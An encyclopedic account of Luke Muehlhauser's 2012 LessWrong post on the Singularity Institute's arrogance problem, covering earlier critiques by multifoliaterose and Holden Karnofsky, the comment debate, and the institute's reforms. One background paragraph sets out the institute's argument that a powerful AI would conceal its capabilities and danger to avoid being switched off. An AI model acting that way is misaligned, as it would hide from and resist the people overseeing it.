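# Luke Muehlhauser's "The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem" (2012)

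## The institute in January 2012 and what the post said

*The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* is a short post that Luke Muehlhauser published on the community blog LessWrong on 18 January 2012. Muehlhauser was executive director of the Singularity Institute (SI, or SIAI in older writing), a small nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. He wrote that the institute seemed too arrogant, and perhaps was, and asked readers for examples and remedies. The post received 307 comments.

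### The institute and its new director

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of AI who never attended college, co-founded the institute in 2000. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. Muehlhauser once described it to Reddit users as "basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group". Yudkowsky was its best-known voice, and his manner divided people. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist who interviewed him for Scientific American wrote that his essays "exude the arrogance of the autodidact", and counted this as part of his charm.

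The institute existed because of the argument that an AI far more capable than people would probably be catastrophic unless somebody made its goals safe beforehand. In a 2011 interview on MIRI's website, Muehlhauser explained that a machine pursues the goal its builders gave it, including the parts they got wrong. Told to maximise pleasure, a powerful enough AI might turn most of the Earth's resources into computers, killing everyone, and fill the solar system with tiny digital minds that repeat one pleasant experience forever. Switching the machine off would not help much, because a clever machine would see that it could not reach its goal once it was off, so it would hide how capable and dangerous it was. Rival teams would also be only months or years behind with machines of their own. The institute called an AI whose goals are compatible with human values "Friendly AI".

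Anyone who accepts this argument will find it hard to describe the work modestly, because everyone's lives are at stake and very few people were working on the problem in 2012.

The argument is also why an AI institute spent so much effort on self-improvement. Yudkowsky had written a long series of blog essays on how to think well, known as the Sequences, and founded LessWrong in 2009 for the community that formed around them. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (December 2011), Muehlhauser argued that because nobody can run a trial intelligence explosion and learn from the result, people have to get the answer right by reasoning alone, against all their usual biases. On this view, training people in rationality was part of the safety work. It also gave the institute's staff a professional reason to talk about how well they themselves could think.

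Muehlhauser grew up an evangelical Christian in Minnesota, lost his faith, and built a popular atheism blog. In April 2011 he moved to the Bay Area and joined the institute as an unpaid intern. One of his first projects was the institute's first strategic plan, which took more than a hundred hours. The institute hired him as a research fellow on 1 September, and he became executive director in November, seven months after he arrived. When he announced the appointment in *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute*, one reader asked whether it would look bad that the director had so recently been an intern. Muehlhauser replied that the institute did not require long service before promotion.

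In a harder question, among the highest-voted, a user called quartz asked what Muehlhauser would do about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". Quartz said that essentially no academics believed the institute did high-quality research. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, replied that he did. Another defender said that the philosopher David Chalmers had called the institute's work on decision theory a major advance, but conceded that such admirers were a minority and that the institute was poorly integrated with academia.

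Muehlhauser had once shared the worry. In March 2011, before he joined the institute, he urged it to publish in mainstream journals, partly because doing so would make it look far more credible. He changed his mind after he joined, because journals meant delays of four months to two years and dozens of hours of polishing, and more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts anyway. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", with the conceptual work already done. In the same video he appealed for mathematicians and computer scientists who wanted "a shot at saving the world", and admitted that this sounded corny. Avoiding journals was reasonable if speed mattered most, but it left outsiders with very little to check the institute's large claims against.

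### Two earlier complaints

People had been telling the institute something like this for a while. A LessWrong user called multifoliaterose, then a graduate student in pure mathematics, made the case at length in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010). It argues that when people hear a claim they find incredible, they think less of the speaker and of whatever else the speaker stands for. If the speaker is known for warning about existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity, the warning loses credibility too. The effect is worse when the claim looks like a bid for status, and it spreads to people who never heard the claim, because they do not want others to associate them with it.

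The main example was Yudkowsky's remark about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague would have to recognise another Yudkowsky if one turned up. Yudkowsky knew of nobody else at present who could do that. Listeners could easily hear this as a claim that his work mattered more than that of almost anyone alive. Multifoliaterose allowed that such a claim might be true, but listeners could not verify it, so they would discount both the claim and Yudkowsky.

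The post concluded from this that Yudkowsky had *increased* existential risk by driving off the capable people most worth attracting, and that a donation to the institute probably did net harm. Multifoliaterose advised donors to withhold their money and tell the institute that they would give only if it required its staff to be careful about what they said. Carl Shulman, who later joined the institute as a researcher, thought that its overall effect on the reputation of the cause was positive. Multifoliaterose understood Vassar to have replied that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to help with the problem, and invited Vassar to correct this account.

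The mechanism is plausible, and it works whether or not the speaker is arrogant or wrong. But the evidence for the size of its effect was thin. It consisted of conversations with fellow students, most of whom, if they had heard of Yudkowsky, did not find him credible. This falls far short of showing that donations did harm. Multifoliaterose retreated somewhat in a note of February 2014, calling the post's picture of the institute "somewhat unrepresentative" and its concerns legitimate but less important than they had seemed.

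The other complaint came from a possible ally, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. In February 2011 he interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute and published his notes. The institute then spent around $500,000 a year and paid Yudkowsky about $80,000. Karnofsky accepted many of its most controversial premises, including that the danger was real, but he doubted that this team could do anything about it. Many impressive people had loose ties to the institute, such as speaking at its annual conference, but few explicitly endorsed both its mission and its ability to carry it out. The people he thought best placed to judge its arguments mostly ignored them or disagreed.

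He wrote in his notes that he saw little he would call "impressive", meaning something that many people have attempted and few have managed, such as patents, publications or commercially viable inventions. The mission did not strictly require any of these, but he argued that if the staff really had rare insight and unusual rationality, they should be able to turn these into achievements that outsiders could recognise. Trying to do so would also hold them accountable "to something other than your own intuitions".

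The institute's side named two strong endorsers, the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas without finding one. The staff said they were already pushing to publish in journals, and blamed the thin record partly on changes of direction. Yudkowsky had dropped Flare, a programming language he was designing, after deciding it solved the wrong problem. They were wary of patents and products, because knowledge that helps people build general AI could bring the danger closer. Karnofsky suggested harmless fields such as speech recognition and translation, and they disagreed about whether even that was wise. Still, they called his view "a fair perspective as an outsider". Karnofsky explained his doubts at much greater length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012).

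Karnofsky's notes contain no complaint about tone, and better manners would not have satisfied him. He wanted the institute to accomplish something that outsiders could see, whereas Multifoliaterose, in the 2010 post, had wanted it to claim less in public.

### "Leveling Up in Rationality"

On 17 January 2012, Muehlhauser posted "Leveling Up in Rationality", the essay that made the institute's perceived arrogance a pressing issue. It opens with the hobbits of *The Lord of the Rings*, who come home to find ruffians in charge and discover that their travels have made them strong enough to deal with it. Muehlhauser had felt the same way on a Christmas visit to Minnesota. He wrote that he was "just so much more powerful than I used to be" and listed his powers.

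Power 0 was curiosity, a wish to know the truth, which Muehlhauser thought he had lacked as a believer. Power 1 was "belief propagation", or carrying a change in one belief through to everything connected with it. The next was scholarship. He looked up the research on whatever he wanted and applied it, and he credited this with his blog's success, better luck in dating, and a move from occasional suicidal feelings to stable happiness. The last was acting on ideas, as when he packed his car and left for California. He admitted that he could have acquired the powers in some other way and that most readers would not get the same results. He closed by imagining a "Level 60 rationalist", perhaps a cross between Yudkowsky and the self-help author Tim Ferriss, and suggested that a few dozen such people might be able to "save the world or something".

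The essay had a lukewarm reception. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, shows an archived score of 51 points and 59 comments. One reader called the essay a self-congratulatory collection of "applause lights", LessWrong slang for phrases that please the in-group and assert nothing. Others were tired of the message because they felt Muehlhauser had already preached it in "What Curiosity Looks Like" on 6 January and "Can the Chain Still Hold You?" on 13 January. The 13 January post has 217 points, so readers were hardly rejecting inspirational writing in general.

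Muehlhauser was puzzled because readers had loved an earlier essay by someone else on the benefits of rationality, which he thought had less content. One reply said that regular readers already knew from his articles that he was clever and hard-working, so by announcing it he broke the rule that a writer should show and not tell. When a defender protested that the achievements were real, the answer was that this made no difference, because the gut reaction to a high-status claim "has nothing to do with truth values". Another critic said that the same story from a new person would have been fresh evidence for rationality training, but hearing it from Muehlhauser for the third time that month showed only that he had not changed his mind.

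Some readers also made a decent case for the essay. It gave concrete examples, recommended things to do, and linked to the articles a newcomer would need, so it hardly fitted the definition of an applause light. One reader liked it as a first LessWrong article for outsiders and had shared it on social networks. Another added two items to a to-do list.

### The arrogance post

Muehlhauser answered the next day with a post that takes about a minute to read. He began by explaining what he had meant to say. There were doubts about whether rationality training does much for people, but there was reason for hope if they could overcome other obstacles such as procrastination, and he had used examples from his own life because those were the ones he had. Some readers had instead heard, "I'm super-awesome. Don't you wish you were more like me? Yay rationality!"

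Muehlhauser called the gap a failure on his own part and placed it in a larger pattern of the institute "seeming too arrogant and (perhaps) being too arrogant". He conceded that the institute seemed too arrogant but left open whether it was.

Most of the rest of the post is a message from an unnamed friend, who explained that Caltech undergraduates and academic mathematicians consider it taboo to advertise yourself. People are supposed to gain status passively, through their achievements, and to appear not to care whether anyone thinks they are smart. The rule applies to everyone from a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, to a complete failure. The friend guessed that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had never absorbed the taboo because neither had formal technical training.

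Commenters with a scientific background recognised the description. The user shminux, who had been to graduate school in physics, called a lack of modesty, real or false, a "major red flag" and the mark of a crank, and noted that Stephen Hawking does not call Hawking radiation by that name. RolfAndreassen, who worked in particle physics, guessed that the norm of modesty arises because hard first-year courses filter out nearly everyone of ordinary ability. The abilities that made a student remarkable at school are then merely typical, and bragging about them sounds childish. He had just come from a meeting where a supervisor told a student to remove "Dr" from the names on her slides, because everyone in the room had a doctorate or was working towards one. Multifoliaterose also agreed with the account, and conceded that the 2010 criticism had been "off-base" to the extent that the norm is *unusually*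 strong in academia.

If able mathematicians almost never announce their ability, and people who overrate themselves often do, then announcing it is evidence of overrating oneself, as well as bad manners. It will count against even someone who is right about their ability, unless they have a published record to offset it. The friend applied this reasoning to Yudkowsky, whose lack of technical publications, combined with a claim of "world-class mathematical ability", would look bad to a mathematician. Readers soon disputed that Yudkowsky had ever made the claim.

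The friend similarly criticized Muehlhauser, who had boasted that everyone in the institute's discussions knew and used "an insane amount" of every major science. The friend wrote that any Caltech undergraduate would roll their eyes at this, because Muehlhauser was evidently comparing them with the general public rather than with working scientists. The list of powers did not impress anyone who wasn't already impressed.

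The friend had taken Yudkowsky's arrogance as a sign of "technical cluelessness", and this was one of the reasons for not donating until after meeting someone from the institute in person. This is a single case, and the friend did eventually donate, so the institute lost only time. But the friend was clearly well disposed, and still had doubts until a personal meeting, which few potential donors would ever have.

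Muehlhauser ended with three questions for his readers: what were the most egregious examples of the institute's arrogance, on which subjects and in which ways was it too arrogant (or not arrogant *enough*), and what should it do? The first question and the title both presuppose that the institute was too arrogant, which his earlier "perhaps" had left open. The second question also leaves open that it might have been too timid on some subjects. The post's archived score is 84 points, compared with 51 for the essay that had caused the trouble.

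## The debate in the comments

Muehlhauser's readers offered many examples and remedies, but they disagreed about what was wrong. Many thought the institute claimed far more than it had achieved. Others objected to its manner, especially how Yudkowsky treated people he thought foolish. Yudkowsky thought critics had invented much of the arrogance because they disliked seeing people attempt something above their social rank. The disagreement bears on the question Muehlhauser had left open, since a group that describes itself accurately but has achieved little so far will seem arrogant without being so.

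### Claims and achievements

One critic, who apologised in advance for the tone, told Muehlhauser that his claims about the powers of rationality looked self-congratulatory and "lame". The critic objected that the institute's staff supposedly knew insane amounts of science, yet could not get one volunteer in 200 to spread some links. In the critic's view, Muehlhauser was the only person there with visibly impressive powers, and he seemed to have been just as productive before he found LessWrong. If so, his productivity was poor evidence that anything he had learned from LessWrong was useful.

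Muehlhauser granted that the institute was not yet good at many things, and said that its work with volunteers had greatly improved in the past month. But he thought Yudkowsky had awesome powers too. He considered Yudkowsky's early work *Creating Friendly AI* confusingly written but far ahead of its time, and said that Google's general AI researchers were among those slowly accepting its position. He called the Sequences "simply awesome" and said that Yudkowsky had also written the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction of all time, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. He said that anyone who still doubted the institute's brainpower should talk to Carl Shulman for two hours.

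Another reader told Muehlhauser to take more of an "outside view" and described how the same list would look to someone who knew only the public record. To that person, Yudkowsky had written something eleven years earlier that he now considered defunct and that was still not a mainstream view in any field. He had also written some esoteric blog posts that some people liked and rewritten the story of Harry Potter. Shulman would seem like a pretty smart guy to the same person.

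A supporter objected that the novel was very useful in arguments about existential risk with people of the supporter's own age, because so many of them had read it and wanted to hear what else its author did. Someone replied that this works only on people who have read the novel. The Sequences have the same limitation, whereas a paper in a mainstream journal raises its author's standing even with people who never read it. This explains why listing Yudkowsky's work did not help, though it doesn't show that the work was poor. The point is close to Karnofsky's complaint of 2011.

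The most common advice was to publish. One reader's first suggestion, "by a big margin", was to produce more new formal results in mathematics. Another called the institute arrogant because it "pretends to be even better than science" without publishing significant papers. This reader conceded that academic publishing might be largely a wasteful ritual, but argued that thousands of people had got through it, so a group of master rationalists should manage it easily. If they were too busy, the reader suggested, they could outline their results and offer a graduate student co-authorship for writing them up. A third reader would have been satisfied with an AI that could play Go or an end to poverty in Haiti.

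The most thorough sceptic doubted that arrogance was the issue, because few readers would mind accurate boasts. The sceptic argued that the institute had boasted of its advances for years without substantiating them. It had also claimed to have solved famous philosophical problems such as free will, but it did not publish the answers, and they did not particularly impress specialists. The sceptic had assumed that the 30 to 40 unwritten papers Muehlhauser had mentioned were about decision theory, the study of rational choice. Muehlhauser replied that they were mostly about strategy. "Otherwise," he added, "I almost entirely agree with your comments." This was a large concession from the institute's director, and he did not claim that the record was better than it looked. A defender, WrongBot, did claim this, calling the decision theories developed by Yudkowsky and the institute's research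 associates groundbreaking. WrongBot believed that they were being written up for publication.

The missing papers were also a warning sign to people trained in physics. Shminux, who had called immodesty the mark of a crank, thought that since Yudkowsky claimed to be doing mathematics, he should post at least a couple of papers a year in the standard format, with proper references, and submit them to conferences or journals. XiXiDu, one of the thread's most persistent critics, compared Yudkowsky with the science fiction novelist Greg Egan, who had co-written a paper on quantum gravity with the mathematical physicist John Baez. Baez had told XiXiDu that Egan was "incredibly smart" and that he felt like a slacker by comparison. XiXiDu wrote that academics should be saying this about Yudkowsky, if it was true.

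Yudkowsky had academic admirers. The user mwengler, an applied physicist from Caltech, trusted him largely because the economist Robin Hanson did, and another reader was reassured that Baez and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson seemed to take him seriously. But mwengler, who had published on interferometers, found Yudkowsky's writing about them incomprehensible and possibly wrong. ScottMessick added that Hanson had gone back for higher degrees to give his contrarian ideas more credibility.

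Muehlhauser had argued in his December video that journals were a poor use of the institute's time, and he now said something similar about Yudkowsky. He thought technical papers would clearly make the institute more credible, but he was "not at all confident" that writing them was the best way for Yudkowsky to reduce existential risk. A commenter called Bugmaster answered that this itself sounded arrogant, as if Yudkowsky were always right and didn't need approval from the "unwashed academic masses". Bugmaster knew that Muehlhauser did not mean this, but said that most people think of publication as a test in which the best scholars in a field look for the flaws in an idea, so anyone who calls the test a waste of time seems to think they already know the result. The user wedrifid thought that only an aggressive reader would take the remark that way, though JoshuaZ had already taken it almost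 exactly that way.

Other readers thought Muehlhauser exaggerated the effort required. Maelin estimated that a programmer could learn LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use, in a day at most, and shminux suggested paying a graduate student to do the formatting. This would save Yudkowsky some hours, but a journal would still take months to decide.

Some readers wanted a quicker way for the staff to prove their ability. Raemon could not tell whether they were reasonably good at mathematics and science or good enough to deserve a donation, and asked if there was a test they could take. Somebody proposed the GRE, the American graduate school entrance exam. Another commenter replied that about 6% of candidates get a perfect score on its mathematics section, so it cannot separate the good from the very good, and that universities are full of people with stellar scores who never accomplish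 anything. A different reader thought testing the staff was misguided, because the institute was asking donors to believe that it was effective, and bright, earnest people have often wasted their efforts.

The boast that mattered most to donors was that a gift to the institute had a higher expected return than a gift to any other charity. One reader could see the logic but found the claim self-serving, since the institute would get the money. To believe it, donors also had to accept that strong AI and Friendly AI are both possible, that the institute would make a real difference to the research, and that extra money would make a real difference to the institute. All of these are less likely to be true together than any one of them alone, and donors had only the institute's word for them, while malaria charities could point to people they had already helped. Another reader also remembered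 the institute making this boast, but could not find where.

### Manner and conduct

When Yudkowsky suggested that critics had invented much of the arrogance, XiXiDu replied by quoting Yudkowsky's essays. In one, Yudkowsky wrote that he left an AI conference early after finding the ordinary researchers "way below the level of the big names". In another, he wrote that general AI researchers were "not even dangerous, as individuals", although the mob of them was. Elsewhere he called a doctorate in AI "negatively useful" and described other people as nowhere near LessWrong's standards of rationality.

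Muehlhauser could "smell the 'arrogance'" in these passages, but asked XiXiDu whether any of the claims was false. The question was reasonable, since Muehlhauser had conceded only that the institute *seemed* arrogant, and if the claims were true, Yudkowsky might have been tactless without overrating himself. XiXiDu thought some of them were false, arguing that quite a few people outside LessWrong were at least as rational as its members, and that Yudkowsky was disparaging researchers whose work his own argument about AI depended on. But XiXiDu considered this irrelevant, because the institute would need the goodwill of outsiders unless it could build a Friendly AI without more money or more mathematicians.

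Another commenter doubted that the quoted claims were true. Several implied that Yudkowsky understood AI better than the vast majority of professionals. The commenter argued that in a field this large, which includes companies such as Google and IBM, such a claim is unlikely to be true of any given person, and that only accomplishments greater than theirs would make it believable. By this argument, Muehlhauser's defence of the tone depended on the very achievements that others complained were missing.

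The user erratio replied that "truth values have nothing to do with tone", and jmmcd thought Muehlhauser was being defensive, because he had asked for examples of arrogance and then judged them by a different standard. amcknight raised a fairer objection, that a few passages picked from more than 700 posts and articles may be cherry-picked. Someone answered that hostile people had ruined several organisations this way, which amcknight agreed was a good point. The quotations are therefore weak evidence of Yudkowsky's usual attitude, though they strongly suggest that an unfriendly reader could easily make him look bad.

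Other complaints were about how Yudkowsky dealt with particular people. One reader wanted him to resist his "natural instinct to declare people stupid", especially when he was basically right. The reader cited an old mailing-list argument in which Yudkowsky had humiliated a man. That man and at least one friend now spent their free time disparaging Yudkowsky and the institute online, and the reader believed that five more minutes of thought could largely have prevented this. Nick Tarleton noted that the incident was five years old.

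Wedrifid thought the worst examples of arrogance were public shouting and abuse, chiefly in the Roko affair, when Yudkowsky berated a user for posting an idea he considered dangerous and deleted the discussion. Wedrifid considered it arrogant for Yudkowsky to believe that sincerely thinking the user was being stupid entitled him to launch into a tirade, but did not object to the opinion itself. This is closer to a charge of *actual* arrogance than any complaint about missing papers, because publishing papers would not rebut it. Raw_Power thought Yudkowsky had done the right thing, but clumsily. Aleksei_Riikonen recalled a different incident, an email exchange the previous April in which people at the institute briefly became heated over their own mistakes, and said Yudkowsky had behaved very professionally in it.

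Readers also disagreed about whether a passage was arrogant. LessWrong's wiki said that the site had "fully and completely dissolved" the problem of free will and told aspiring reductionists to solve it for themselves. This sounded like gloating to brilee. Wedrifid logged in to delete the passage, but left it alone after finding that Yudkowsky had written it. Thomblake defended it as an exercise that the wiki should not spoil. ScottMessick had independently reached much the same solution and was used to seeing philosophers present it politely as one position among many. He found it refreshing that Yudkowsky simply called it a solution.

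Solvent suggested that Yudkowsky say the true but arrogant-sounding things, because everyone already expected it of him, while the rest of the staff copied Shulman's careful manner. The staff could even ghost-write for him. Another reader objected that this would make the institute hard to distinguish from Scientology or a political party, and Solvent largely dropped the ghost-writing idea. The proposal also would not have required Yudkowsky to change, though most of the complaints were about him.

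In 2010, *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, by the user multifoliaterose, had accused Yudkowsky of driving people away. Multifoliaterose now partly withdrew that criticism and accepted that academic modesty has disadvantages as well as advantages, but still thought that even the best people should see themselves as part of a vast undertaking. XiXiDu agreed, and said they would probably never have criticised the institute if more of its people had been like Shulman, Karnofsky or the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

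### The status explanation

Yudkowsky thought that some people have an "instinctive alarm" that goes off when somebody pursues goals beyond their social status, and that these people then "invent data to fit the supposed pattern". He did not know what the alarm felt like, so he found it hard to guess what set it off.

A reader told Yudkowsky that the phrasing of his comment's first sentence had sounded arrogant. Yudkowsky believed this, but he wanted a theory that explained more. He said the people who called the institute arrogant often also found the hero of his Harry Potter novel an unbearably snotty little kid. He thought any theory of why they called the institute arrogant should explain that dislike equally well, and he quickly dismissed theories that did not. He was interested in people's reaction in the first half-second and distrusted the reasons they gave for it afterwards.

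This test has some merit. Readers don't dislike Harry, a fictional schoolboy, for failing to publish in journals, so if the same readers dislike both him and Yudkowsky, the lack of papers can't be the only reason they dislike Yudkowsky. Thomblake drew the parallel that the status explanation requires, saying that critics tell Yudkowsky he can't save the world because he isn't Superman, and tell Harry he can't invent spells because he is only a student.

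But bad manners explain the dislike of both just as well. Yudkowsky wrote Harry as well as the essays, and Harry is often rude. One reader's friend wanted to punch him by chapter five, partly because "no kid is that disrespectful". ArisKatsaris also found Harry insufferable and blamed his horribly bad manners, but he loved LessWrong and had given the institute hundreds of dollars. If he had disliked Harry for aiming above his rank, he should have disliked the institute too. Yudkowsky's theory is also hard to refute, because he distrusts stated reasons and so can discount whatever his critics say about why they are annoyed.

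Yudkowsky had written that people make up the arrogance because he acts above his rank. One commenter accepted this explanation but concluded that he really was arrogant, since arrogance consists of acting above one's rank, at least as a good first approximation. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had to be arrogant in this sense to do his job. This definition settles the question Muehlhauser had left open, but it also makes "arrogant" much less of a criticism. "Please keep on being arrogant!" the commenter told Yudkowsky, but added that it would do no good to act as though he were too important to learn from other people.

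Others doubted that anyone had enough status for what the institute was attempting. The user sixes_and_sevens summarized its message as warning people about a threat they had probably never considered, claiming to be the best people to deal with it, and asking for money. The user said only a character played by Will Smith could succeed with that message. Someone replied that if saving the world took more status than a person can have, the world was lost even if it would otherwise have been easy to save.

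One reply was that credibility was the issue. People who want money from strangers have to do "a little dance" to earn it, and while being too busy to dance isn't arrogant, expecting the money anyway would be. NihilCredo defended the dance because a funder hears from a thousand projects for every one it can support and cannot study them all in depth, so it is far more efficient to ask each for some standard sign of competence. Sixes_and_sevens agreed in principle, but had seen too many tall, well-spoken men from affluent backgrounds raise ridiculous sums from others like themselves with empty presentations. That is a good reason to want better signs of competence, but it does not help a group that offers none.

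### Did Yudkowsky claim "world-class mathematical ability"?

Yudkowsky challenged readers to support this remark by Muehlhauser's friend, writing "Find someplace I call myself a mathematical genius, anywhere". One reader had asked around and found nobody who could recall him making the claim. That reader remembered him wishing he were better at mathematics. Another had seen him describe himself as something like a "spoiled math prodigy", gifted as a child but never pushed, and put his knowledge at about the level of a third- or fourth-year mathematics student. Somebody at the institute said that it had at times considered hiring him an advanced tutor, and that he was "pretty damn good at math" but not at the level of Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006.

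The best evidence on the other side came from a first-time commenter, jeremysalwen, who cited Yudkowsky's essay "The Level Above Mine". In his account, Yudkowsky implied that he was approaching the physicist E. T. Jaynes in brainpower, was surprised that an acquaintance knew somebody smarter than him, and immediately thought about how to prove otherwise. Yudkowsky had to "confess" the "possibility" that he was not a genius like Jaynes or the mathematician John Conway, but treated it as about equally possible that he had merely studied too little mathematics as a child. Jeremysalwen accepted that Yudkowsky never called himself a mathematical genius outright, but thought he came close to saying so.

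Yudkowsky was right about the wording, since nobody produced a passage in which he claimed world-class ability. But the friend didn't necessarily invent the claim. A mathematician whose peers don't rank themselves beside Conway, even tentatively, could easily remember that essay as making it.

Other people had also inflated Yudkowsky's reputation. TheOtherDave recalled him saying that writing an AI was not so hard for someone with the right talents, and that he held back only because it would be immoral. Wedrifid flatly denied that Yudkowsky had ever said this, and TheOtherDave became less sure of the memory. Solvent, an admirer, first credited Yudkowsky with explaining most of the big questions in philosophy, but later conceded that many of the solutions might not be original. One reader called this sort of thing a "Chuck Norris problem", in which the stories about a person become exaggerated.

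A more modest account of Yudkowsky's mathematics did not reassure the user private_messaging, who argued that someone so worried about AI, who talked constantly about Bayesian reasoning (using probability theory to revise beliefs), ought to have studied the subject properly. Listeners would politely assume that he had. Private_messaging also said that belief propagation, which Muehlhauser had listed among his powers, is in general a problem no known method solves quickly for a large network of beliefs. To someone who had programmed such networks, advice to "update all your beliefs" sounded stupid.

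### What readers said about their own support

Thomblake doubted that the calls for more papers meant much, and asked whether anyone, including the people making them, would behave differently if the institute published more. A long-standing donor answered that the shortage of papers was one of the main reasons they sometimes had doubts about giving. Another reader expected many people to feel the same, since some visible output is one of the most basic things a donor can ask for. Antigonus took "publish more papers" as shorthand for defending the institute's unusual ideas well enough that many experts outside its own movement would take them seriously, and said that doing so would change a lot of people's behaviour.

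Others had different reasons for not donating. TheOtherDave, who knew the institute only through LessWrong, thought its work seemed to have negligible expected value and would not be noticeably more likely to donate if it became 50% less arrogant. Still, TheOtherDave used the ratio of people's boasts to their accomplishments to judge how likely they were to be crackpots, so boasting could have indirectly lowered the value TheOtherDave assigned to the institute's work. The user faul_sname preferred charities with demonstrated results, but held back mainly because there was little evidence that the institute's cause was urgent. One person did donate, but for the entertainment value of Yudkowsky's writing, as one might support a webcomic.

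The commenters were all still reading LessWrong and cared enough about the institute's image to comment on the post, so they are a poor sample of the people its manner might have put off. Several said they did not mind arrogance or even enjoyed it. XiXiDu had talked to many people who had left the site and now spoke badly of it, and said their number was growing.

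## What the institute changed, 2011 to 2013

In May 2012, four months after the arrogance post, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. Muehlhauser replied with a list of what he had changed since joining the staff. The list shows that much of the reform was already under way when he asked his readers for advice.

### Karnofsky's critique

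Karnofsky's piece mostly disputes the institute's argument about AI, but it also repeats several of his 2011 complaints about the organisation. He still found the endorsements weak. Supporters had pointed him to Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but he had not seen either publicly agree with the institute's specific views. After watching them speak at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, he suspected that they disagreed with the institute. He also thought it kept passing up chances to test itself against outside standards. He considered its new strategic plan and monthly updates an improvement, but found their goals either basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as more papers. Output per person seemed low to him, and the core staff seemed to spend much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training.

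Karnofsky's closest complaint to a charge of arrogance was that the institute had a "poorly grounded belief" in its own superior rationality. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he thought they didn't prove that their author was rational, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't prove that their author could play. He would have been more impressed by successful companies, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power.

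Karnofsky said that the staff rated themselves more highly than the evidence allowed. He was accusing them of actual arrogance, a possibility Muehlhauser had left open in January. Karnofsky did not object to their manners, and even praised them for caring more about being right than about being polite.

Karnofsky thought this overconfidence did practical harm. When outsiders rejected the institute's arguments, its staff would tend to conclude that the outsiders were less rational instead of sharpening or re-examining the arguments. They would hire people who shared their preconceptions and listen mainly to them. Karnofsky named no particular hire or ignored critic, but in 2010 multifoliaterose had attributed to Michael Vassar a view that fits this description well: that anyone put off by Yudkowsky's remarks was too irrational to help.

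The staff would also trust untested theories too much. The institute hoped to work out in advance how to give an AI safe goals. Karnofsky imagined that it had built such an AI and that 100 of the world's most intelligent people with relevant experience had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. On this view, overconfidence was more dangerous at the institute than at an ordinary charity, because the institute might get only one attempt.

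Karnofsky was also bothered by a theft of $118,803, more than a fifth of the institute's $541,080 budget that year. He dated it to 2009. Muehlhauser wrote 2010 in his first response but 2009 in a longer one in July, so 2009 is probably right. By July the institute had won court judgments requiring two former employees to repay the full amount, and had recovered several thousand dollars.

Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than donating. Muehlhauser had read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong but not yet clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour.

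### Muehlhauser's list

In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser compared the institute in May 2012 with how it was before September 2011, when it hired him and Louie Helm, its director of development. Before those hires, the institute had published very little peer-reviewed research, had no working donor database, and ignored its accountant's recommendations. Anyone who wanted the basics of AI risk in plain language had to read the Sequences, which run to more than a million words, or an academic chapter by Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser said all this had changed, but claimed only that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

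Several of the institute's changes were under way before the arrogance post, which falls in the middle of this period, so the post does not account for all of them. The institute had released its strategic plan on 26 August 2011, and the announcement, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), called it part of a wider effort to be more transparent. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), the first of the monthly reports, came out two days before the arrogance post and describes much of the rest. Helm had finished the donor database in December. A new treasurer was in training, work on better bookkeeping had begun, and the staff were holding regular dinners. Muehlhauser had written six chapters of *Facing the Singularity*, the plain-language introduction that he later put on his list. A research associate was preparing a new template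 for the institute's papers.

The publications are the closest match to the advice in the thread. Muehlhauser said more peer-reviewed work would appear in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He was also directing a dozen papers, with remote collaborators doing all but 5% to 20% of the hours. This resembles one reader's suggestion that the staff outline their results and let a graduate student write them up. But the December progress report already lists three research articles under way, so the thread can at most have encouraged a plan Muehlhauser already had.

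The change most likely to have been prompted by the thread is a paper on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory that people should choose as if they were also deciding for anyone who reasons exactly as they do. Muehlhauser called it the institute's "major public technical breakthrough", but said that nobody had written it up in a form most researchers in the field would understand. The institute had now hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain it in a leading philosophy journal. Briggs's work on decision theory had twice appeared in an annual selection of the best philosophy papers. Critics in the thread had wanted this kind of paper, but the thread may not have prompted it. One of the institute's defenders had believed in January that a write-up was already in progress, and Muehlhauser did not mention the arrogance post when he described the contract.

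Other items were unrelated to arrogance. Staff now kept work logs, the institute tracked what its large projects cost, and three or four people regularly checked its bank accounts. Nothing on the list dealt with how Yudkowsky treated people he thought foolish, the other main complaint in January.

### Money or "a gap in general rationality"

Yudkowsky commented that the improvements "would not and could not have happened" without more funding than in previous years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that the donor database, the strategic plan and the progress reports had cost very little, and that a list of open research problems had taken him 16 hours. He said other improvements had cost less than things the institute had already paid for, such as apartments in Berkeley for visiting fellows. Yudkowsky replied that it had cost money to employ Muehlhauser, Helm and Amy Willey, the chief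 operating officer, and to keep "trying things until something worked".

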